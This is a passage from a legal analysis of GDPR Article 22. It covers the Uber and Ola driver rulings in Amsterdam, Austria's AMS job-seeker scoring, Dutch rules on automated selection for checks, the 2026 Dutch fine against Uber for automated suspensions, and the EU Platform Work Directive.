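The appeal court readily found that deactivation significantly affected the drivers. They could no longer earn money through the app or recover what they had invested in their work, and Uber had ended their contracts. The accusation could also harm them elsewhere, for example with the authority that licensed them as taxi drivers. Uber had warned in an email of August 2020 that it might report suspected criminal offences to the police. The court also found that Uber had profiled the drivers, because it used their data to assess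 their performance, reliability and behaviour.

That left the question of whether a human had really taken part. Uber said that one or more members of the risk team had investigated each case manually. The court found that Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". It identified several gaps:

- Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions.
- Uber did not make clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had.
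- Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and had then decided on the basis of that conversation whether to close the account.
- Nothing showed that Uber had contacted these three drivers or let them respond before it deactivated them.

The first two gaps correspond to the guidelines' requirements of actual influence and competence. The figures the court mentioned would have been useful evidence of influence, but figures on how often the team cleared drivers the software had flagged would have been more direct.

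According to BDK Advokati, Uber's privacy notice in the period the court examined said that the company used automated decision-making, and gave the deactivation of users found to have committed fraud as an example. The notice appeared to contradict Uber's account to the court and is unlikely to have helped its case, although a company can describe its own procedures carelessly.

The court held that Uber had not shown the reviews to be more than a symbolic act. Several later descriptions state this finding more strongly. Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, records that the court found the reviews to be only a symbolic act. Fountain Court Chambers, whose member Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer, also presents it as a finding about the reviews themselves. Because of how it divided the burden of proof, the court didn't need to determine whether the Krakow employees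 had studied every file with care or clicked through hundreds a day.

### Who had to prove what

Under Article 150 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure, a party that relies on facts must prove them, unless a special rule or reasonableness and fairness require a different division of the burden of proof. The drivers claimed that Uber's decisions were solely automated. The appeal court kept the burden of proving this on them, but it placed a heightened duty on Uber to give reasons for its denial, because Uber held most of the relevant information.

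The driver first states what he knows, which may be only that he received a standard message, that nobody called him and that Uber described its decision as final. Uber must then describe in detail what its employees did. If its answer is detailed enough, the driver has to prove his claim. Otherwise, the court treats the claim as insufficiently contested and accepts it.

The appeal court accepted the drivers' claim without requiring them to prove anything about the risk team, because Uber had not contested it in enough detail. A similar principle had helped Uber in 2021, when the District Court accepted its account of its procedure because the drivers had not contested it.

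The deactivation ruling does not formally reverse the burden of proof, even in part, a possibility raised in slides on collective actions published on Zwenneblog (2023). Who bears the burden could decide a case. Suppose Uber had produced a log showing that two trained employees had each spent forty minutes on a driver's file, with notes on what they had considered. The driver would then have had to prove that the log was misleading, and would probably have failed. If the burden had passed to Uber, any serious doubt remaining at the end would have counted against the company.

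Uber arguably had to prove that a human had really decided on the deactivations. Articles 5(2) and 24 of the GDPR require controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply with it. In a case against Facebook on 15 March 2023, less than three weeks before the appeal rulings, the Amsterdam District Court held that data protection law departs from the ordinary rule of proof and that the controller must prove its processing is lawful. One can reply that a controller must demonstrate compliance only with rules that apply to it, and the parties disagreed about whether Article 22 applied at all. But that reply would let a company benefit from keeping poor records, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to demonstrate compliance.

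The appeal court's solution avoids the worst version of that problem, because a company with no records will usually lose. Like the Bundesgerichtshof's later presumption about credit scores, it requires the company to provide the details, since the company can obtain them. Neither approach helps the person affected much against a company whose records are detailed but inaccurate.

### The driver who had an interview

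The appeal court treated the four drivers in the deactivation case differently, and comparing them shows what it found persuasive. BDK Advokati numbers them 1 to 4. Uber sent each a message saying that it had deactivated the account for fraud and that the decision was final, but only the message to driver 3 described the alleged behaviour.

Uber also stated that it had interviewed driver 3 in person before deactivating him, and nobody disputed this. The court considered that the interview made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible. It therefore found that he had not been subject to a solely automated decision, and it also rejected his claim to an explanation of the logic. The other three drivers won, although Uber had described the same software, protocols and two-person review for all four.

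An interview can make a difference to a review. For example, the software might flag a driver for repeatedly taking a much longer route than the app suggested. An employee who compares the recorded route with the protocol may well confirm the fraud. If the driver tells her that a bridge was closed that week, she can check this and learn a fact missing from the software's data. A conversation also makes it hard for a company to close an account before anyone has looked at the case.

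But the interview doesn't show that the employee could change the outcome. She might read out the accusation, listen politely and then confirm the kind of decision that nobody had ever reversed. For drivers 1, 2 and 4, the court asked about the reviewers' qualifications and influence. For driver 3, the undisputed interview was apparently enough, even though it reveals little about either. A company that wanted to stay outside Article 22 at low cost could conclude that it should telephone people before dismissing them.

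BDK Advokati concludes from the ruling that people must have a real opportunity to express their views before such a decision. That would be good practice, but the guidelines do not require a conversation for human involvement to be meaningful. A loan officer can study an application thoroughly without calling the applicant. The lack of contact was one of several gaps in the case of the three drivers who won, and it is far from certain that they would have won if Uber had documented everything else.

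The interview might also matter less since the SCHUFA ruling, which came eight months later. Driver 3 could now argue that the fraud signal was itself the decision and that the interview came too late to make it any less automated. He would need to show that the risk team nearly always followed the signal, and it is unsettled whether the ruling covers signals that a company produces for its own staff.

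### Rides, prices and driver profiles

In the other two appeals, the parties mainly disputed how the systems affected drivers. Nobody at Uber decides by hand which driver gets the next passenger. Ola's privacy policy mentioned automated decision-making without human intervention, according to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the Ola case. The appeal court disagreed with the District Court about how much several of these systems affected drivers.

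Uber's "batched matching" system pairs waiting passengers with available drivers. The court observed that a driver may receive fewer offers as a result, or none, so the system determines how much work drivers can do through Uber and how much they earn. It applied similar reasoning to upfront pricing, which Uber uses for every passenger a driver carries. This produces a series of decisions that together determine the driver's income.

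This reasoning depends largely on the phrase "taken as a whole". A single price that is fifty cents too low hardly affects anyone significantly, but for a driver who completes sixty rides a week, the shortfall comes to €30 a week, or about €1,500 over fifty working weeks. Judging each ride separately would put the system outside Article 22 however much a driver lost over the year. Adding the rides together better suits a rule about significant effects, but it also brings a great deal of routine software within the Article's scope, since almost any system that a platform applies to its workers thousands of times will eventually affect their earnings.

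At Ola, the appeal court's order covered the "fraud probability score", which estimates how likely a driver is to commit fraud, and the earnings profile, which classifies drivers by what they earn. According to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), Ola used both in automated decisions about work and fares. This use explains why the order could cover profiles, which by themselves only describe drivers. A driver with a poor fraud score, for example, might be offered less work without ever being accused of fraud.

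Ekker also includes Uber's rating of drivers among the functions that the court classified as automated decisions. This is the least obvious item on his list, because passengers provide the individual ratings and the average has no effect until Uber uses it. But Uber's software calculates the average, and drivers cannot judge whether the company treats them fairly unless they know how Uber calculates it and what depends on it.

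### What the companies had to explain

The immediate result for the drivers who won was access to information. The appeals concerned requests under Article 15, which gives people access to their data and, for solely automated decisions, to meaningful information about the logic involved. The court did not have to decide whether the drivers had committed fraud.

Uber had to state the factors its decision-making took into account and their weight at an aggregate level. In the Ola case, the court said the information must be complete enough for a person to understand the reasons for the decision. Academics had previously disagreed about whether Article 15 requires more than a general description of a system. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), a note on the three judgments, the legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš reads them as requiring a real explanation of the decision.

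Both companies objected that fraudsters and competitors could exploit this information. A driver who knows that the software flags three cancelled rides in an hour can indeed stop at two. The court held that this risk did not justify withholding everything, and that the companies could give a partial explanation, without the details that would make evasion easy. The Court of Justice took a comparable position on trade secrets two years later in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

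Uber did not comply with the court's order to explain its decisions about two of the deactivated drivers. In October 2023 a court in Amsterdam held that Uber therefore owed €584,000 in penalty payments, as ADCU announced. According to Eurofound's record, Uber would owe another €4,000 for each further day of delay. At that rate, €584,000 corresponds to 146 days. The sum was almost four times the amount in the default judgment, though probably a small expense for Uber.

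The rulings did not settle whether Uber may set pay and allocate rides automatically. On 2 September 2026, drivers from Britain, the Netherlands and other countries began a class action in Amsterdam, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of “gig workers”*. The claimant organisation, WIE International, argues that both practices breach Article 22 and that none of the exceptions applies. Uber's most natural defence is that its contracts with drivers make automation necessary, because no human could match and price so many rides within seconds. That defence seems fairly strong for allocating rides, but it is weaker for using personal profiles to decide what an individual driver earns, since a platform could calculate fares from distance and time alone.

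### Drivers whom a human did review

The European Commission published a study in April 2025 that called the Uber and Ola cases "prime examples of successful strategic litigation". Metikoš considers them only a partial victory, because the appeal court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Under this reading, a driver has no right to learn how the software worked if an employee genuinely reviewed the case, even if the software's signal was the main reason for the decision.

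The dispute is about how to read an awkward sentence in Article 15(1)(h). It gives people a right to know of "the existence of automated decision-making, including profiling ..." and, "at least in those cases", to receive meaningful information about the logic involved. The court acknowledged that the Dutch text could also cover partly automated decisions, but read the provision more narrowly based on the English and French versions. It also relied on the 2018 guidelines, which describe the right in connection with solely automated decisions.

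Metikoš replies that in the English and French texts, "at least in those cases" can refer just as well to automated decision-making in general. He adds that the guidelines never say that people lack this right when a decision is only partly automated. He points to a 2020 ruling in which the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for information even though the decision at issue was not solely automated. But he accepts that the court's reading is understandable because the provision is so unclear.

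On the wording alone, the court's reading seems slightly more natural, because the sentence explicitly refers to Article 22. Metikoš has the better argument about what people need. He also worried that the draft AI Act gave affected people no right to an explanation. Article 86 of the final Act provides one for decisions based on certain high-risk systems, even if the decisions are not solely automated. For other systems, people still depend on the GDPR. Driver 3 was interviewed and at least learned what Uber accused him of, but unlike the three drivers whom Uber never called, he could not find out how the software had come to suspect him.

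## Officials who decide with a score in front of them

Uber struggled to show that anyone had really looked at three drivers' files. Public agencies that give their staff a score rarely have that difficulty, because an official meets the applicant or opens the file before signing the decision. The disputed question is how far the score has already determined that decision. Austrian courts spent five years on this question in a case about job seekers, and the Dutch government has tried to answer it for tax returns and benefit claims.

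### The Austrian employment algorithm

In 2016 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began to develop software called AMAS. According to *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), AMAS calculated how likely a job seeker was to be employed for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used the person's age group, sex, country group, education, health impairments, caring duties, occupation and earlier career, as well as the regional job market and how long the person had been registered with the AMS.

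The result placed each job seeker in a group with high, medium or low chances. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the service concentrated on finding work quickly for people with high chances, and offered intensive support of every kind to those with medium chances. People with low chances could still receive 90 to 95 per cent of support measures, but not expensive specialist training, which might have improved their chances.

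An adviser could change the group. Under the service's guidelines, advisers were to use the result as a starting point for a conversation about the person's career and reasons for being unemployed, and then decide for themselves. If a job seeker disagreed with the adviser's assessment, the adviser had to record the disagreement. The conversation could matter a good deal because AMAS left out motivation, addiction, debts and housing, and reduced education to three levels. AMAS might place a 54-year-old bookkeeper with a chronic illness in the low group even though a former employer had promised her work. An adviser who asked would learn of the promise and could move her to a higher group.

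The service planned to make AMAS compulsory for its advisers from January 2021. On 16 August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited it from that date, unless the service had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority thought that no statute authorised this kind of profiling clearly enough, and that Article 22 applied as well. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to the advisers. But it considered these guidelines neither binding on the service nor open to outside review, and it could not rule out that some advisers would rely on the score alone. It later added that shorter appointments made this more likely.

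The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention. It treated whether advisers routinely adopted the score as a separate question about how well the service controlled its staff. That separation is hard to defend, because routinely adopting a score is nominal involvement under the Working Party's guidelines.

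### Whether the adviser's last word counted

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA ruling and overturned the lower court's judgment two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It held that calculating the score could itself be the automated decision if the score was decisive for the grouping and this significantly affected the job seeker. It did not matter that the adviser made the final decision, because the lender in the SCHUFA case did too. The service's training and instructions might show that the grouping did not rest on AMAS alone, but AMAS could still be decisive.

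The Austrian judgment also bears on the dispute over whether SCHUFA covers organisations that calculate their own scores. The court applied the ruling even though the employment service both produced the score and used it. It observed that separating the calculation from the decision might be a pure formality. However, it did not discuss the three-party arrangement that the Court of Justice had stressed, so the judgment contains little argument against limiting SCHUFA to outside suppliers. Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), decided on 11 June, repeats the general test.

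The court sided with the employment service on one point, finding that the statute governing the service described its task and listed the permitted data clearly enough to allow it to estimate people's chances. But nothing in the statute satisfied the exception in Article 22 for decisions authorised by law. Much therefore depended on how advisers used the score. The lower court had not established which other factors they considered or how much weight those factors carried, so the court sent the case back to establish these facts.

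On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban a second time. PPC Land reports that the court relied on detailed safeguards. Advisers interviewed every job seeker before assessing their chances. They could read an explanation of the classification and ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and the service tracked those corrections so that it could step in if advisers simply accepted what AMAS produced. The court concluded that advisers were authorised "or even obliged" to depart from the calculated value, and that their involvement was substantive.

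This is far more than Uber had offered the Amsterdam appeal court, and tracking corrections was a sensible precaution. But the reported findings concern rules, training and controls, and don't include how often advisers moved someone to another group. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The court replied that nothing indicated these advisers would do so despite their instructions. A pilot had been running since the end of 2018, and its records could have been used to test that assumption.

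By 2025 those records had probably gone. The ban also covered storing the data, so in autumn 2020 the service deleted everything connected with AMAS, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The service put the loss at around €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said that it would not revive the project and that one would probably use AI today instead of regression. The court therefore approved the human review in a system whose compulsory use never began. It allowed no ordinary appeal, although the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

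### Dutch conditions for selecting people to check

The Dutch tax, benefits and customs services use software more narrowly, to choose which returns and applications an official should examine. Dutch law exempts public bodies from the prohibition in Article 22 for many routine decisions, but not for decisions based on profiling, and such selection usually involves profiling. In March 2024 the state advocate, the government's lawyer, advised that being selected probably could affect a person significantly, though he stressed how uncertain this was. On that view, many selection systems might have lacked a legal basis.

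The state secretary responsible for taxation then consulted the AP, the Dutch data protection authority. It replied on 10 October 2024 with its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), a reading of the law for which it did not investigate any actual system. In its opinion an agency may select cases automatically without a specific statute if it meets five conditions:

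- it has examined the risk of discrimination in advance and dealt with it;
- it periodically checks whether discrimination occurs all the same;
- the selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human intervention;
- the selection does not automatically have other significant effects;
- the person can learn enough about the selection.

For the third condition, the AP expects the official to know how the selection rule works and how it influences the eventual decision. This requirement was not explicit in the 2018 guidelines. If the computer in effect decides who receives a home visit, and the official does not know exactly how the rule works, the decision is still solely automated. The AP also rules out selection criteria that nobody can properly test, such as the weights in a neural network, because they could deprive people of an effective challenge in court.

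Tax returns are an example of how this is supposed to work. Software might flag first-time home owners because they often make mistakes. An official then checks whether this particular owner has made one. The resulting assessment is based on her own return rather than on an assumption about first-time owners, and it falls outside Article 22. If the software does not flag a return, no official sees the assessment before the taxpayer receives it. That is a solely automated decision with a legal effect. Because it rests on figures from the taxpayer, her bank or her employer, the AP considers it free of profiling and covered by the Dutch exemption, with general administrative law providing the necessary safeguards.

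The argument is convincing for tax because the official can check whether the software was right by asking for the mortgage statement and comparing it with the return. An Austrian adviser could not check a job seeker's score this way, since no document shows whether someone will be in work next year. An official can correct a mistaken suspicion about the past much more easily than a mistaken prediction, so the AP's approval of selection for checks doesn't extend to scores like those of AMAS.

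### Whether the advice fits the SCHUFA ruling

Three state secretaries replied for the government in December 2024, in a letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch House of Representatives, as *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2024). They concluded that selection of the kind the AP had described did not lack a legal basis, and that prohibited automated decisions did not occur in the great majority of government processes. The government declined to compile the list that members of parliament had requested of all algorithms that might be unlawful, partly because the work would fall to the people already entering algorithms in a public register. It admitted that agencies could improve their safeguards and promised to study some cases.

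In January 2025 the MP Ergin asked whether the Court of Justice had interpreted the rules more strictly in SCHUFA than the AP had. The state secretary for justice, Struycken, answered in the Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025) that he saw no sign of this. He thought SCHUFA showed that a human's presence is not enough, and that the AP had taken account of this by insisting on meaningful intervention.

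Struycken's answer overlooks a difference between the two tests. The Court of Justice asked how much the outcome depended on the score, whereas the AP asks what the official knows and examines. An official who understood a model thoroughly and interviewed every applicant, but still followed the score nearly every time, would have a good chance of passing the AP's test and could well fail the Court's. The tests mostly give the same result for tax assessments, because the amount depends on what the official finds. But the choice of whom to examine can depend entirely on the software. Under SCHUFA, that choice would be a prohibited decision if being examined significantly affected the taxpayer, so the AP's conclusion depends on its view that being examined normally does not.

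Fatma Çapkurt criticised the advice on different grounds in a Dutch law journal. She found the five conditions hard to understand in light of Article 22, because they do not determine whether a decision rests solely on profiling, and she thought the AP had overlooked the right to respect for private life. Her article prompted the parliamentary questions and answers in Van Nispen, Van Marum and Struycken (2025), in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*. The two state secretaries accepted that the conditions do not fully match Article 22 and explained that the AP had written them for cases outside the prohibition. This is a fair reply for the conditions on discrimination, but the third and fourth conditions determine whether a case falls outside the prohibition.

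Two of their other answers are weaker. They stated that the Court of Justice had not ruled on national laws that allow exceptions, although the SCHUFA judgment sets out what such laws must contain. They also said that, as far as they knew, agencies used automated selection only to decide whether to look further, and that consequences followed after meaningful human intervention. The government had declined to make an inventory, so it was not in a good position to know this. It also conceded in the same answers that a citizen who lacks information about the process cannot establish what part the selection played.

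### When being checked is the harm

The AP does not normally regard extra questions, a later tax assessment or even a full audit of a self-employed person's books as significant effects. It also does not count a higher chance that the authorities will discover a genuine mistake. Few people would disagree in the case of a single letter asking for receipts.

It makes some exceptions. An unannounced home visit can significantly affect someone if it results from automated selection alone. So can repeated intrusive investigations that happen because software once flagged the person, and a risk label that an agency stores for other uses or shares with bodies that may act on it. In these cases the harm comes before any final decision and remains even if the official finds nothing wrong.

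The AP also considers that selection can significantly affect a group if its members constantly face a much higher chance of corrections and investigations. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people, of whom 100 have made a mistake. If the agency checks 40 per cent of one group and 5 per cent of the other, choosing people at random within each, it will find about forty mistakes in the first group and five in the second. Every correction may be legally correct, but if the agency then updates its selection rule using the mistakes it found, the first group will seem eight times as unreliable, and its members can expect still more checks.

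An official who handles these files one at a time cannot see the pattern, however careful she is. Only someone who compares the groups can find it, so the required periodic checks can reveal what human review of individual cases cannot. The AP does not say how large the increased risk must be to count as significant. Its test is whether a type of decision could significantly affect people, regardless of what happened to a particular person. Germany's Bundesgerichtshof has since required actual reliance on a credit score. The Dutch approach seems more workable for a public agency, because the agency has to design its selection before it knows whom the software will flag.

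### The duty to ask what a recommendation rests on

In Britain, an older rule of administrative law may apply even when an official's involvement is meaningful enough to take a decision outside the special rules on automation. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) argues this from the *Tameside* case of 1976. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools and had to select pupils for them before the school year began, but teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council's plan unreasonable and ordered it to carry out an earlier scheme for comprehensive schools.

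Lord Diplock examined whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew of the teachers' threat but had not informed himself adequately, because he had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

When software rates a benefit claim as high risk, the rating, like the teachers' threat, gives the official a reason for concern, but its importance depends on facts she may not have, such as how often claims with that rating turn out to be in order. Huq argues that where AI materially influences a decision, the authority must inquire into the suitability and reliability of the system as well as the facts of the case. How far it must go depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. The AP's condition on the official's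 knowledge does not require this inquiry. An official can understand that a rule flags first-time home owners without knowing whether they make more mistakes than other people.

The duty has limits. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to investigate. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have believed it had the information it needed. The fact that further inquiries would have been sensible is not enough. But the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

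The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests more searching review where it threatens fundamental rights. Huq believes the existing standard is adequate, because once an authority relies heavily on a recommendation, information about its reliability becomes central to a rational decision. His approach has the advantage that courts would not need a new threshold. But Craig's doubt seems justified where an authority has looked into its software's reliability but done so badly. If the authority has a supplier's report showing good results on a different population, a judge might well find that a reasonable authority could have been satisfied with it. An authority that never asked how well its software works would be much easier to challenge, but the person affected would first have to discover that it used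 software.

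## Automatic suspension of drivers: the 2026 Uber fine and the EU platform work rules

On 17 August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 for suspending and removing drivers by software alone. It found no human reviewer in these suspensions, so there was no review to assess. By contrast, the Austrian job advisers and Dutch tax officials had a case in front of them before they decided, and in the Amsterdam lawsuits Uber could at least cite its risk team in Krakow. EU lawmakers had already responded to such practices in 2024 with a directive that lets only a human suspend or dismiss a platform worker, but most member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting it into national law.

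### The complaint of 171 French drivers

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, filed a collective complaint with the CNIL on behalf of Uber drivers, eventually 171 of them. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, had helped drivers request data about the automated decisions that affected their work. Because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) led the investigation under the GDPR, and the CNIL cooperated on the evidence and the draft decision. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists two earlier AP fines from the same complaint: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

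The third decision, published by the AP on 21 August, concerns incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system temporarily deactivated accounts when it detected signs of fraud or when customer ratings fell too low. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the signs of fraud included needless detours that raised the fare and trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete.

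The AP classified all of these as solely automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process", according to the CNIL's summary. The effect was significant because a driver with a blocked account can't accept rides or earn from them. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. Uber has since stopped both violations, according to the European Data Protection Board.

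### The size of the fine

The AP calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, which PPC Land puts at about €44.5 billion. The fine is about 1.85 per cent of that, or roughly a week's turnover. The GDPR allows up to 4 per cent for this kind of infringement, which would have been about €1.78 billion. The ceiling is based on turnover in the financial year before the fine, not turnover during the infringement, so it rises if the company grows while the investigation continues.

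Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, €1.2 billion in 2023. All the authorities in the European Economic Area together imposed about €1.15 billion in fines in 2025. The AP has not said how Uber's fine is divided between the automated decisions and the missing information.

Uber has appealed and may never pay this amount. It is still contesting the fines from 2023 and 2024. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled or companies were challenging close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then. A Luxembourg court, for example, sent Amazon's €746 million fine back to the regulator.

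### Uber's defence

Uber called the fine disproportionate. It said that its policies include human review and that drivers can dispute a suspension. According to Uber, suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and it permanently closed a suspended account only after a person had reviewed it. It also denied ever having automated a permanent deactivation, including those for low ratings, through which 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts in 2021.

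The small number of drivers is relevant because the GDPR requires authorities to consider how many people an infringement affected and how much damage they suffered. The fine comes to more than €6.5 million for each of the 126 drivers. But that figure of 126 covers only one year out of five, 2021, when pandemic restrictions still limited travel. It also excludes temporary suspensions, which were probably far more numerous. The AP has not published a total for those either, as The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* noted, so outsiders cannot easily judge Uber's argument. In any case, a fine has to deter a company of Uber's size, and an amount proportionate to the earnings of a few hundred drivers would hardly do that.

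Uber's reported statements don't quite agree on whether it ever automated permanent deactivations. Sterling reports that Uber said it never had. The Next Web reports that Uber said it "no longer" removes drivers permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. Both are journalists' paraphrases, so the difference may not reflect what Uber said.

If Uber can show on appeal that an employee confirmed each of these deactivations, the court will presumably ask what the employee did, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in 2023. Uber would find that difficult to answer for deactivations based on low ratings. An employee can check a suspected detour against a map, but if a driver averages 4.3 stars and the threshold is 4.5, she can only confirm that the average is below the threshold, unless she also reads the complaints and considers whether passengers marked the driver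 down for traffic, prices or his accent.

### Whether a later review can repair a suspension

Uber's best argument is about the temporary suspensions, because a driver loses very little if software wrongly blocks the account for twenty minutes and an employee then restores it. The Amsterdam District Court reasoned similarly in 2021, when it held that Uber's automatic blocks fell outside Article 22 because they had no long-term or permanent effect. The AP has now reached the opposite result for the same kind of block, and Uber will probably cite the 2021 judgment in its appeal.

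The AP's position is more convincing for suspensions of a day or more. The 2018 guidelines mention a prolonged effect as one sign that a decision is significant, but do not require it, and losing all income from a platform is serious for someone who depends on it. Even if suspensions were "usually" brief, some drivers could still have waited for weeks.

A review that restores a driver's access to the app doesn't restore the working hours lost during the suspension. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of this group said the companies later cleared them. These are the workers' own accounts, and the proportion in Europe may well differ because Texas has different rules. Suppose a platform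 suspends 1,000 drivers for two days each and its reviewers then clear 450. If each driver would have earned €150 a day, the cleared drivers lose €135,000 in total, even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

A later review helps Uber legally only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 allowed the automatic suspension. Uber would most plausibly rely on the contract exception, since a fraudulent driver can keep cheating passengers until someone reviews his case.

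That argument is fairly weak for detours and uncompleted trips. A passenger overpays by a few euros, and Uber can refund her. An employee on duty could also look at the signal within the hour, so automation is hardly necessary. The argument would be much stronger if a passenger had just reported an assault. The European Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have helped Uber here, because it allowed a company to automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

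Compensation helps a driver who has lost income more than a review does. According to Sterling, PersonalData.io is preparing a class action seeking compensation. A payment would still not make the suspension lawful, and drivers who lost one evening's earnings are unlikely to claim individually.

### A case without reviewers

The AP found that there was no human reviewer, so it did not have to decide how carefully one must work. An investigator can establish the absence of a reviewer fairly easily. System records that show an account closing two seconds after a fraud signal, and that contain no employee's name, leave little room for dispute. It takes much more evidence to prove that an employee named in the records had no real influence, as the 2023 appeal judgments showed.

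The fine may therefore make nominal review more attractive. A company that wants to avoid a similar fine could have someone confirm each suspension before it takes effect. This would cost little, and the records would show that a person had confirmed each suspension. The AP would then have to examine how much time the employee had, what she saw on her screen and how often she disagreed with a suspension. The decision against Uber offers little guidance on any of these points.

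### Fares and rides that nobody could review one by one

Adding a reviewer is at least possible for suspensions, but hardly possible for the decisions at issue in the class action that drivers began against Uber in September 2026. That case concerns how Uber automatically sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. An extract from the summons, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, defines the group as everyone who has completed at least one Uber ride as a driver since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom.

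Suppose a platform has 50,000 drivers who each complete sixty rides a week, so it sets three million fares a week. Reviewing each fare for five minutes would take 250,000 hours, the weekly work of 6,250 full-time employees, and passengers would wait five minutes longer for every car. At ten seconds per fare, about 208 employees would be enough, but they could do little more than approve the fare on the screen. A person could meaningfully decide how the formula works or check a sample of fares for errors, but Article 22 concerns the decision about an individual, and a person who designed the formula has not considered a particular driver's fare.

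If the court agrees with WIE International that Article 22 covers these decisions and that no exception applies, Uber would have to change the system itself, because hiring reviewers would not be enough to comply. The claimants want Uber to stop the practice and destroy the personal data it has used for its pricing and allocation models, including training data. They also argue that Uber had no legal basis for training the models on this data, and that it unlawfully sent drivers' data to the United States between August 2021 and November 2023.

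They also want compensation for lost income and for what they describe as permanent surveillance at work, and they are claiming the profit Uber made from the data. WIE International commissioned a preliminary estimate of the losses from the economic consultancy Oxera. In the Dutch data, 48 per cent of drivers had come to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The British figures were 66.7 per cent and £5,337.

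These figures warrant some caution because the claimants paid for the study and its data come from access requests, which drivers with falling incomes may be more likely to make. By the same estimate, just over half of the Dutch drivers did not lose income. A fall in earnings after a software change also does not prove that the software caused it, because fuel prices, competition and the number of drivers changed too. But Uber has the complete data and could produce a better estimate if it believes this one is wrong.

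### Decisions that only a human may take

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, treats suspensions and fares differently. Under Article 10(5), a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that is equally detrimental. Article 10(5) has none of the GDPR's exceptions for contracts, consent and national statutes. The rule also covers self-employed workers, so a platform can't avoid it by classifying its drivers as independent contractors.

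The rule does not depend on how long a suspension lasts. The directive's preamble defines restricting an account as any limitation on a person's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments. An automatic block for suspected fraud would breach this rule even if an employee lifted it after an hour, and no later review could make it lawful. The directive thus avoids the dispute about temporary suspensions that Uber's appeal will have to resolve under the GDPR.

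Article 10(5) contains no exception for emergencies. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver is drunk, software may alert an employee but may not block the account. A platform therefore needs someone on duty at night, which is a burden for small companies but manageable for large ones. A platform with 50,000 drivers that receives signals about 1 per cent of them each week has 500 cases to review. At twenty minutes each, these take about 167 hours a week, the work of just over four full-time employees. The platform also needs enough staff to cover nights and weekends.

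It is less clear when an unfavourable allocation of rides becomes a restriction. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo because its system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. Deliveroo had not suspended these riders, but the preamble's definition seems to cover their treatment, since the system's assessment of them reduced their access to assignments. If so, a human would have to take such decisions, while matching a passenger with the nearest driver could remain automatic.

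For pay and work allocation in general, the directive requires platforms to supervise their systems and disclose information about them, including the main parameters and how much each one counts. Uber could cite these rules in the class action to argue that lawmakers would not have regulated the automatic pricing of individual assignments in such detail if Article 22 already prohibited it. The argument has some force, but the directive also covers systems that only support a human decision, and it leaves rights under other EU laws untouched. A pricing system can therefore be subject to the directive and still be unlawful under the GDPR.

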